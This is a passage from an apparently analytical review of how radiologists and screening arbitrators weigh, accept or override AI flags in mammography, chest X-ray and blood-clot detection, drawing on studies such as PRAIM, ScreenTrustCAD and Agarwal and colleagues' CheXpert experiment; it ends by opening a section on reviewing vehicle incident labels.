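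Both results could also arise if readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round. Every reader worked first without the tool and then with it, so this reluctance would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the tool had no influence. The change was larger on the missed cancers (32 points) than on the false alarms (18 points), which suggests that the missing marks did matter. A group that read the images twice without the tool would have shown whether readers became more reluctant without it.

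Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms, but to avoid adding marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. These goals conflict because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the threshold, which adds marks.

In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. The study included 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of them with cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention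 could produce both the benefit and the harm, since it saves effort when the tool has marked the tumour but draws the eye away from the tumour when it hasn't.

A mark also gives the reader something specific to check. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women and a first reader's marks. The first reader was a commercial AI for about half of the cases and a human for the rest. The radiologists, as second readers, could accept a mark, dismiss it or add their own. The table pools the results for AI and human first readers and counts each breast separately.

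| First reading | Number | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Correct flag | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly left unmarked | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Second readers removed about half of the false alarms but found fewer than two in five of the missed cancers. In rare cases they dismissed a correct flag, which arbitrators in real screening programmes have also done.

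When the first reading was wrong, these readers were about twice as likely to correct it if it came from the AI as if it came from a human, mainly because they removed more of the AI's false alarms. Whether they corrected a mistake also seems to have depended on how easy it was to recognize. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign lumps. Their extra scrutiny of the AI didn't make up for its larger number of false alarms. The final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did.

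Reviewers may change a decision because AI output prompted them to look again or because they deferred to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising a mammogram rating after seeing AI output. Some said the output alerted them to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

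### Too little weight on a good model

The strongest evidence that reviewers trust AI too little comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model called CheXpert. The model was more accurate than 78% of them. Before the radiologists began, the researchers showed them the model's published results and 50 examples of its output. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the model was inaccurate.

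The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the model's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability of each disease. The model's predictions were also probabilities, so the researchers could see how far a radiologist's estimates moved towards them.

Most participants (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the X-rays of 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 X-rays without the model and then again with it. The last two groups are the important ones for measuring trust, because the same radiologist judged the same image with and without the model.

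The model's predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's by 18%. But the predictions didn't bring the radiologists' estimates closer, on average, to the verdict of the five chest specialists who set the standard, while clinical history did.

To measure the weight that radiologists gave the model, Agarwal and colleagues used an altered version of Bayes' rule:

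final odds = (likelihood ratio of the model's prediction)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*.

Let *b* be the weight a radiologist gives the model and *d* the weight they give their own reading. If the two sources are independent, someone who follows Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The researchers define automation neglect as *b* below *d*, which means the radiologist gives the model too little weight relative to their own reading. They estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88.

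Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 10%, and the model's prediction is 20 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. If the evidence is independent, the probability should rise to 69%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 24%. The typical radiologist in the experiment recommended treatment or follow-up once the probability reached one-third, so this patient would receive neither.

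A radiologist should discount evidence that overlaps with their own, so a low weight on the model isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers therefore compared three versions of the formula. One assumes that radiologists fully allow for the overlap. It puts *b* at 0.53 and *d* at 1.02, so they still underweight the model, though by less. The version with *b* at 0.26 assumes that they ignore the overlap, and it fits their answers much better. The direction of the error is therefore more certain than its size.

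### Why good advice didn't help on average

Giving good advice too little weight should only reduce its benefit. Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist who made only this mistake would still gain from the model. Radiologists fail to improve because they also make the other mistake, correlation neglect.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and for one patient a radiologist puts the probability at 40% and the model puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats the model's prediction as independent of their own counts it as further evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's final estimate is about 50%, higher than either starting figure. But if the shadow that worried the radiologist were really disease, the model would probably have given a higher probability, so its prediction of 30% might be a reason to worry less.

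The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although the best combination of their own reading and the prediction would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how someone who ignored the overlap between these two sources would respond to the model. They then measured how the radiologists' error changed, where error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' yes-or-no verdict.

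| Expected response of someone who ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than justified | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

When each group is weighted by its share, the gain in the first is about 2.4 points and the losses in the other two total about 2.6, so they nearly cancel.

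The model helped most when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that nothing was wrong. A hospital might therefore do better to hide the model's uncertain predictions.

Clinical history probably helped because it was easier to use. A cough or a blood test result comes from outside the image, so radiologists are less likely to count the same evidence twice, and they weigh such facts every day.

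The model may slightly improve reviewers' accuracy on average. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment using 15 findings instead of the two that Agarwal and colleagues focused on, and scored each answer as right or wrong. The error rate was 9.91% without the model and 9.39% with it, or about one fewer mistake in every 190 answers.

Martin also found that less accurate radiologists improved more when calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) was held equal, and that among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated ones improved more. The second pattern is plausible because people who know when they are likely to be wrong know when to take advice, but it was not statistically significant in several of the smaller samples Martin checked.

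Older software for marking mammograms had similarly uneven effects on readers. According to Roy and colleagues' summary of work by Povyakalo and others, it raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. An average over both groups would hide the serious harm to the best readers' performance.

A model's advice can also improve a reader's sense of when they are right. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists with a model's support were more confident when correct and less confident when wrong. Working alone, two of the 11 radiologists met the study's standard for good calibration, but eight did with the model.

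Agarwal and colleagues' results have two important limits. The study used the specialists' verdict as a stand-in for the truth, so following the model counted as an error when the model was right and the specialists were wrong. CheXpert also dates from 2019. If radiologists gave a much better model the same small weight, they would lose more of its potential benefit.

### How neglect and bias fit together

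A radiologist can underweight a model and still be misled by its mistakes. Suppose a patient has the disease, and the radiologist puts the probability at 45%, above the one-third threshold for recommending follow-up. The model then makes an error, giving a prediction that is 20 times as common in healthy patients as in patients with the disease. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist's probability falls to 28%, and the radiologist drops a correct recommendation. If the radiologist gave the prediction full weight as independent evidence, the probability would fall to 4%.

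Wrong advice lowers the accuracy of anyone who uses advice at all, even someone who uses it perfectly. The drop in accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues measured shows that their radiologists relied on the AI's suggestions, but not that they relied on them too much. To show that, a study would have to compare the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones, at the error rate the radiologists had reason to expect. After ten correct suggestions in a row, they had little reason to expect that 30% of the rest would be wrong.

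A low average weight on an AI's advice can also hide a few large reversals. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 members of the public to estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21. Participants then saw whether an AI judged each person more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants 61%, but participants left their estimates unchanged in 79% of cases. They made their largest revisions when they had been confident and the AI contradicted them.

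The formula that Agarwal and colleagues used predicts instead that less confident people move further. If someone gives full weight to advice that is 76% accurate, a contradicting verdict should raise their estimate from 10% to 26%, or from 40% to 68%. Kovach and colleagues found that the average answers fit a simpler rule much better, in which people ignore advice that agrees with them and move about 56% of the way to 50% when it disagrees. Under that rule, an estimate of 10% rises to 32%, while one of 40% rises only to 46%.

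This would explain how people can seem stubborn in general and still abandon confident, correct opinions. It also fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the model made radiologists less accurate when they were confident that nothing was wrong. But the participants were not experts, and they saw only a verdict, whereas the radiologists saw a probability. The Bayesian-style formula also fitted about a third of the participants better than the best alternative did. The 0.26 is best understood as a summary of many radiologists' answers, rather than the weight each of them gives the model in every case.

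The experiments also presented the advice in different forms and gave readers different reasons to trust it.

| Experiment | What readers saw | Share of advice that was wrong | What readers knew about its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | A suggested rating | 12 of 40 | Ten correct suggestions came first |
| Taib and colleagues | Scored marks, or none | 28 of 60 | Little previous experience of using AI |
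| Sossavi and colleagues | A first reader's marks, or none | 446 of 1,760 | Performance figures and common failures of the AI |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A probability for each condition | The model's natural errors | Published results and 50 examples |

Readers who received a list of the AI's common failures were quick to correct it, while those who had just seen it succeed ten times followed it when it was wrong. That makes sense, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. A warning also may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review, describes clinicians who followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

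The most plausible pattern is that reviewers give too little weight to a flag or probability they can examine and dispute, and too much trust to an image the software has left unmarked. The evidence for underweighting is stronger and comes from the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without help, though from only one model. The evidence for overtrust comes largely from ten readers and 14 missed cancers, in an experiment where everyone used the tool in the second round.

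### What a test full of errors can't show

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane contrasts the study by Taib and colleagues with another that appeared a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane concludes that the outcome depends on who reads with the algorithm. The choice of cases may matter just as much, because a test made up largely of cases the tool gets wrong measures the harm from those errors but little of the tool's benefit.

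In Taib and colleagues' test, the tool found no cancer on 20 mammograms, but 14 of those 20 women had cancer. In real screening, about 1 in 1,300 images left unflagged by the classifier that Kelly and colleagues studied contains a cancer. Checking less carefully when the software finds nothing was therefore a bad policy in the experiment, but it is much closer to sensible in a clinic.

Even if the effect were just as strong in practice, the total harm could be modest. Among 10,000 screened women, about 80 have cancer, and Kelly and colleagues' classifier would miss seven of them. If readers' sensitivity on those seven fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss about two more cancers. If their sensitivity on the 73 cancers that the classifier flags rose by three percentage points, they would catch about two more, which would offset the loss. But the women harmed would not be the women helped, and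 a service could reasonably care about who is harmed as well as how many.

The effect could be stronger or weaker in a clinic, however. A reader there sees hundreds of unmarked images in a row that turn out to be normal, which could build far more trust than ten correct suggestions in a laboratory. Most flags turn out to be false, so the same reader could learn to dismiss them. Months of clinical work might therefore strengthen both automation bias towards unmarked images and automation neglect of flags.

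Even without software, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, computer aids reduce this effect when they are accurate but lead people to miss more cancers when they are not. Readers know to keep looking when half or two-thirds of the women in an experiment have cancer, so such experiments may understate both the value of a correct mark and the danger of a missing mark.

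Clinics also have safeguards that these experiments lacked. A screening reader can look at earlier mammograms, and a second reader may catch what the first one missed. A radiologist's mistake at work can also harm a patient and the radiologist's reputation, whereas a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

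Researchers plant errors because natural ones are rare. Taib and colleagues' experiment included 14 missed cancers. A single reader would have to go through about 20,000 mammograms to come across that many missed by Kelly and colleagues' classifier.

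## Which overrides of imaging models proved right when patients were followed up?

In a clinic, nobody knows whether a reader's decision is right when it is made. Further tests soon show whether the reader was right to recall a woman, but women who are sent home don't get those tests at that point. Clinical data are therefore much better for judging the AI flags that readers accepted than those they rejected.

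Comparing whole groups of patients doesn't show which overrides were right. In a large randomized trial in Sweden, 82 of 53,043 women screened with AI support had an interval cancer within two years, against 93 of 52,872 women screened without it, according to ecancer. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Even a larger one would show only that one screening method was better, not how many of the 82 women the software had flagged and the radiologists had dismissed.

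### Alerts and "normal" tags in German screening

The largest body of evidence comes from PRAIM, a study inside Germany's breast screening programme. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either suspects cancer, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used a viewer with software from the company Vara.

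The software tagged 59% of the mammograms in this group as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases before they opened the images. It classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but showed an alert only after a radiologist had read the images as clear. This alert, known as the safety net, marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept it and change the reading, or reject it. The remaining mammograms had neither a tag nor an alert.

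Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and rejected 1,156. Radiologists also suspected cancer in 8,032 mammograms tagged "normal", so these went to a consensus conference.

| | Alerts that radiologists accepted | "Normal" mammograms sent to a conference |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Share of cases with cancer | 18.9% | 0.25% |
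| Share of recalls with cancer | 37.7% | 1.0% |

Radiologists who deferred to an alert were right nearly one time in five, while those who sent a mammogram the software had tagged "normal" to a conference found a cancer about once in 400 times. This gap doesn't prove that the software has better judgement than the radiologists, because alerts cover the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms and the "normal" tag covers the least suspicious 59%, where there are few cancers to find.

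Many of the 8,032 cases may not have been overrides. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. If the other radiologist raised the suspicion, they did so without seeing the tag.

Whether these referrals were worthwhile depends mostly on the recalls that followed, because a conference takes a few radiologists' time, while a recall frightens a woman and puts her through more tests. Radiologists at the conferences recalled 1,885 women without cancer and 20 with it, or about 94 false alarms per cancer found. These recalls did more harm than good if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the weighting used in the earlier screening example, but were barely worthwhile if it is as bad as 100.

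The same data contain weak evidence that the tag also made radiologists miss cancers. The software scored the control group's mammograms too, but the radiologists read them in other viewers and did not see the results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 women in the control group whom the software classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. Radiologists also spent less time on the tagged mammograms, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert.

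Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The difference is only just larger than chance would readily explain, and the two groups weren't comparable. Radiologists chose the viewer for each mammogram, and some read the "normal" ones in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and reweighted their data to allow for it. After reweighting, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group. The counts of tags and alerts above haven't been reweighted.

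### The 1,156 rejected alerts

Radiologists overrode slightly more than half of the alerts they saw. Nobody knows how often they were right, because a rejected alert didn't lead to a biopsy, or even to a conference unless the other radiologist had independently suspected cancer.

If the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists dismissed had cancer as often as those whose alerts they accepted, about 219 left with an undiagnosed cancer. The true number is probably much lower, because the radiologists had looked at each marked area and presumably accepted the alerts that looked worst. It could even be zero, in which case the radiologists spared all these women needless worry.

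A much smaller number would be enough to make rejecting the alerts a bad policy. If one missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, recalling all 1,156 women would have been better as long as more than about 23 of them had a cancer that further tests could find. The real break-even point is probably lower, because accepting an alert causes fewer false alarms than this calculation assumes. An accepted alert leads first to a conference, and the conferences recalled only half of the women concerned.

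Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for cancers in these women after two to three years. That will help, but a cancer that doctors find in 2024 may have been invisible in 2022, in which case the radiologist who rejected the alert made no mistake.

The accepted alerts are open to a similar doubt. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond a milk duct and in some women never will. Accepting an alert may have led some of these women to treatment they didn't need. Eisemann and colleagues also probably go too far in stating that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts, since the second radiologist's suspicion alone would have sent a woman to a conference.

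### Does it matter who raised the flag?

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm allows a comparison of how radiologists treat the software's flags and how they treat each other's. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how two radiologists and a classifier from Lunit each read 55,581 mammograms without access to one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists, not necessarily the same ones, held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. They could see the classifier's scores and the areas it had outlined.

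In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, the team later sorted the flags by who had raised them. The first two columns of figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the third is their product.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Share of flagged women with a cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
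| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28% |

In consensus discussions, radiologists overrode 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. Of 1,886 women flagged only by the AI, they recalled 86, of whom 19 had cancer. Of 1,858 women flagged by only one radiologist, they recalled 263, of whom nine had cancer. The AI's flags therefore led to about a third as many recalls but twice as many cancers found. Early, possibly harmless cancers don't explain the gap, since invasive cancer was found in 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3% of those recalled after a single radiologist's flag.

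Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists rely less on a flag from software than on one from a colleague. If so, the radiologists required stronger evidence of cancer before acting on the AI's flags, and some of the 1,800 women they dismissed should have come back for tests.

But a high yield among recalled women doesn't prove that the radiologists were too strict. If most of the cases flagged only by the AI were clearly harmless and a few were obvious cancers that both radiologists had missed, an unbiased panel would recall only those few, and its recalls would have a high yield. To detect a double standard, we would need to know the cancer rate among the borderline cases, not the average over all recalls. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers point out that the signs on these mammograms may be less obvious to a radiologist, which is almost true by definition because two radiologists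 had already looked and seen nothing.

Whether the radiologists were right depends on how many of the 1,800 women they dismissed had cancer. Recalling all of them would have been better if more than about 35 had a cancer that further tests could find, assuming a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms. The trial biopsied only women whom the radiologists had recalled, so its first results couldn't show how many of the dismissed women had cancer. The team planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed.

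The evidence is stronger for mammograms flagged by two of the three readers. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI didn't, the panel recalled 360 women (57%), nine of whom had cancer. When the AI and one radiologist flagged it, the panel recalled 244 women (39%), 61 of whom had cancer. The panel was more likely to recall a woman when the second flag came from a radiologist than when it came from the AI, even though a second radiologist's flag was a much weaker sign of cancer. Undetected cancers are unlikely to account for this. For the two groups to have had the same cancer rate, nearly one in five of the 269 women whom two radiologists flagged and the panel dismissed would need to have had cancer, even if the panel dismissed no cancers in the other group.

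The gap was smaller in a German study with a similar design but different software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covered 15,356 screened women. Subtracting its totals for different combinations of readers gives the results for each kind of disagreement.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer |
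|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the software | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 6.7% |
| Only radiologists | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 3.1% |

Here too the panel acted on a larger share of the radiologists' flags than of the software's, but among the flags it acted on, the software's were more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. With so few cancers, that difference in yield could be chance. The share of all flagged women found to have cancer was almost the same in both rows, at about 1.2%.

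Nine of the ten cancers that only the software flagged were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. The 13 cancers it missed included four that were triple-negative, a type that tends to be aggressive and has fewer treatments. Yield counts every cancer equally, so it doesn't reflect this difference. The radiologists found about as many cancers by overriding the software's low scores as by accepting flags that only it had raised, and some of those found by overriding were more urgent. Overall, though, the software caught about as many of the more dangerous types as the average radiologist did, but not the same ones.

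### What NHS arbitrators did with correct flags

Warren and colleagues reran old screens, so they knew what later happened to the women their arbitrators dismissed. They analysed 45,602 women from two London screening centres and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases, some with the opinions of the two original human readers and others with the first reader's opinion and the Google classifier's boxes.

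The table shows how arbitration changed the results. "Before" treats a flag from either reader as a recall.

| | Two human readers: before | After | Human and AI: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity: cancers found at that screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity: interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity: cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

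The human readers had missed most of the interval and next-screen cancers, so a classifier could help most with these. With the AI as second reader, the pair flagged about a third of them, more than twice the share flagged by two humans. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. Of 371 such cancers, 31 were still flagged after arbitration in the arm with AI, compared with 21 in the arm with two humans.

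The classifier had wrongly flagged 3,124 of the healthy women whose cases the arbitrators saw, and the arbitrators overruled it on 2,307 of them. They also overruled it on 93 women with cancer, so 96% of their 2,400 overrides were right. Of the 93 cancers, doctors had originally found 13 at that screen, 28 in the interval before the next screen and 52 at the next screen.

### Were the 93 overrides mistakes?

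Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, say that the arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the AI in these cases. In hindsight, all 93 women should have been recalled. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was a mistake, and arbitrators can override too often even when 96% of their overrides are correct.

About 3.9% of the 2,400 women whose flags the arbitrators overruled had cancer within 39 months. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, recall is justified when the chance of cancer is above 2.0%, so recalling all of these women would have been better than recalling none.

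But the calculation assumes that a recall would have led to a diagnosis in all 93 cases. The study used old mammograms, so nobody ran the further tests. Some cancers that appeared two or three years later may have been too small to confirm, and others may not have existed yet. If a recall would have found only the 13 cancers that doctors found at that screen, the rate falls to 0.5%, and overriding was clearly right.

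The location of the classifier's boxes narrows the range a little. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women.

| What the classifier had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's two or more cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In the last group of 36 overrides, the classifier flagged women who had cancer, but the boxes it drew marked harmless tissue. The arbitrators who dismissed these flags had read the marked tissue correctly. Further tests might still have found the cancers by luck, but the arbitrators had no reason to expect that, so it would be odd to call these overrides errors of trust.

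Without them and the nine women whose cancers had no recorded location, there were 48 cancers in 2,400 overrides, or 2.0%, almost exactly the threshold. The data therefore can't show whether the arbitrators overruled the classifier too often. The answer depends on how many of the 48 cancers further tests would have confirmed, and on how bad it is to miss one.

The arbitrators had some good reasons for doubt. In the 93 women, the classifier had drawn an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. A correct box is less convincing among wrong ones, especially without scores to show which box the classifier rated highest.

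The arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the classifier doesn't analyse, for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. In two-thirds of those cases, they reported that the earlier images had changed their decision. These women may have had cancers that grow slowly enough to look unchanged after three years. We would need the same figures for the 2,307 correct overrides to tell whether earlier images did more harm than good.

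The overrides of the 13 cancers that doctors had found at the original screen are the most likely to be real mistakes, since other readers had recalled the women from the same mammograms. Even these overrides may have little to do with distrust of AI, because two panels will sometimes disagree about a difficult image whether a human or an AI flagged it. The arbitrators dropped 26 of the 352 cancers found at that screen when they worked from two human readers' opinions, and 24, including the 13 that the AI had flagged, when they worked from one human's opinion and the AI's.

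Still, the readers probably missed some cancers because they were inexperienced with AI. Only one of the 22 had used it before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 example cases with the answers. At the end, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcium deposits. None of the readers learned during the study which of their overrides were wrong.

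### Rejected flags for blood clots

Hospitals have used some classifiers long enough for researchers to see whether override rates change with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 chest scans read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of one American hospital system. The sites introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022, and 53,880 of the scans have an AI result.

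When the tool detects a clot, the radiologist sees an orange alert with a preview of the relevant image and a heat map over the suspicious area. When it doesn't, the scan has a grey marker. The alert usually arrives after the radiologist has opened the scan.

On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. This difference could reflect the tool's error rates rather than greater trust in its negatives. Radiologists who were always right would produce the same figures if 16% of the tool's positives and 3% of its negatives were wrong. Since only about a tenth of the scans showed a clot, even an accurate tool would be wrong more often when it reported a clot than when it reported none.

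In absolute numbers, the two kinds of override were almost equally common. Radiologists rejected a positive result in 1.74% of scans, or about 940, and diagnosed a clot despite a negative result in 1.57%, or about 850.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive results in the first year after the rollout began and 12% by the second year, after which the rate levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of negative results throughout.

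### Learning or automation bias?

Radiologists may have learned that the tool was better than they had thought, or they may have stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and the rejection rate is consistent with both.

Suppose 85 of every 100 positive results are correct. Radiologists who reject 12 of the 100 might be picking out 12 of the 15 false ones, in which case every override is correct and they miss only three false results. Or they might be rejecting 12 at random, in which case about ten of the patients they clear have a clot, and 13 patients without one receive treatment they don't need. The rejection rate is 12% in both cases, so someone would have to check which of the rejected results were correct to tell them apart.

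The fall may also have other causes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured time from the first rollout in 2019, but some sites joined as late as 2022, so the later averages include radiologists who were not in the earlier ones. The supplier also improved the interface during this period. Hospitals may have encouraged agreement with the tool to avoid missed diagnoses.

Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected positive AI results. Those at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% in the first year, 30% by the second and about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that some radiologists deferred too much at first and later regained their independence. Steadily growing automation bias wouldn't explain this rebound, at least among the most sceptical radiologists.

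The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of positive results to rejecting none. This could happen without blind acceptance, because most radiologists saw few positive results. The median was 5.4 scans a month after the rollout, which implies about seven positive results a year. A radiologist who rejects 12% of them on average has roughly a 40% chance of rejecting none in a given year. With so few results, chance can also give a radiologist a high rejection rate, so part of the rebound may be noise.

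Judging radiologists by their override rates can also be misleading, because the rates don't measure how often they looked at the tool's evidence. The quarter of radiologists who moved the cursor over the preview image least often did it for about 8% of alerts, and the quarter who did it most often, for about 45%. Both groups rejected 19% of positive results. The first group may have been ignoring the tool while the second checked it closely.

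### What the second scans can show

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also followed patients who had another scan within 30 days. The results seem to favour the tool in one direction and the radiologists in the other.

| First scan | Second scan: both see no clot | Both see a clot | Only the radiologist sees a clot | Only the AI sees a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist saw a clot | 54.2% | 14.6% | 31.2% | 0% |
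| Only the AI saw a clot | 65.4% | 30.8% | 3.8% | 0% |

The percentages are based on very few patients. Of 35,896 patients with a first scan, only 1,375 (3.8%) had a second within 30 days, and for most of those, the radiologist and the tool had agreed on the first scan. The percentages and test statistics in the paper are consistent with groups of 48 patients in the first row and 26 in the second, so the 30.8% represents eight people.

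The patients who had another scan weren't typical either, because a doctor who orders a second scan within a month usually has a reason, such as new or worsening symptoms. Roughly 500 patients had a first scan on which only the AI saw a clot, and about 95% of them didn't have a second scan within a month. If most of them stayed well, the radiologists' overrides were probably right more often than the 26 rescanned patients suggest.

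A later scan also doesn't show whether a clot was there before. Patients diagnosed with a clot receive blood thinners, which stop it growing while the body breaks it down. If a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool didn't detect, and neither found one a few weeks later, the radiologist may have been wrong the first time or the treatment may have worked, and the 54.2% figure is consistent with either explanation.

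The more worrying cases are the eight patients in whom the radiologist rejected the tool's result, but the radiologist and the tool both found a clot on a later scan. These patients may have gone home without treatment. However, a new clot could have formed between the scans, particularly in patients already at high risk. For 17 of the 26, both found no clot on the second scan. This supports the radiologists' overrides but doesn't prove them right, because untreated clots can also dissolve.

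In 15 patients, radiologists saw a clot on both scans and the tool detected none on either. These could be real clots of a kind that the tool can't detect. But the second reading isn't independent evidence, because the radiologist can consult the first report and may look for the clot described there. The tool's two results aren't independent either, because if it missed a clot once, it may well miss it again for the same reason.

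The death rates don't show whether radiologists were right to override the tool, because they combine patients whose radiologists overrode it with all the others. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, although 30-day mortality was 4.3% before the rollout and 5.1% after it. The later period also included the Covid-19 pandemic.

Specialists could check this more directly by rereading the disputed scans without knowing what the radiologist or the tool had concluded. The hospitals have about 1,800 disputed scans, 3.3% of those with an AI result. Rereading each year's disputed scans separately could also show whether radiologists had stopped making bad overrides or good ones.

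## How well can people check incident labels made from vehicle data?

A radiologist who doubts a classifier can look at the scan itself, but someone reviewing a vehicle incident may have either video of the road or only a replay that software has drawn from the vehicle's own records. The mistakes they can find depend largely on which of these they have. They also have no test that can confirm a near miss the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Researchers therefore often measure how well people agree with each other, with a rule or with an official record, although such agreement doesn't show that a label is correct.

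### How software finds events in a driving log

A vehicle can record its speed, braking, steering and the positions of nearby road users many times a second. Almost all driving is uneventful, so software has to pick out the few seconds that a person should review.

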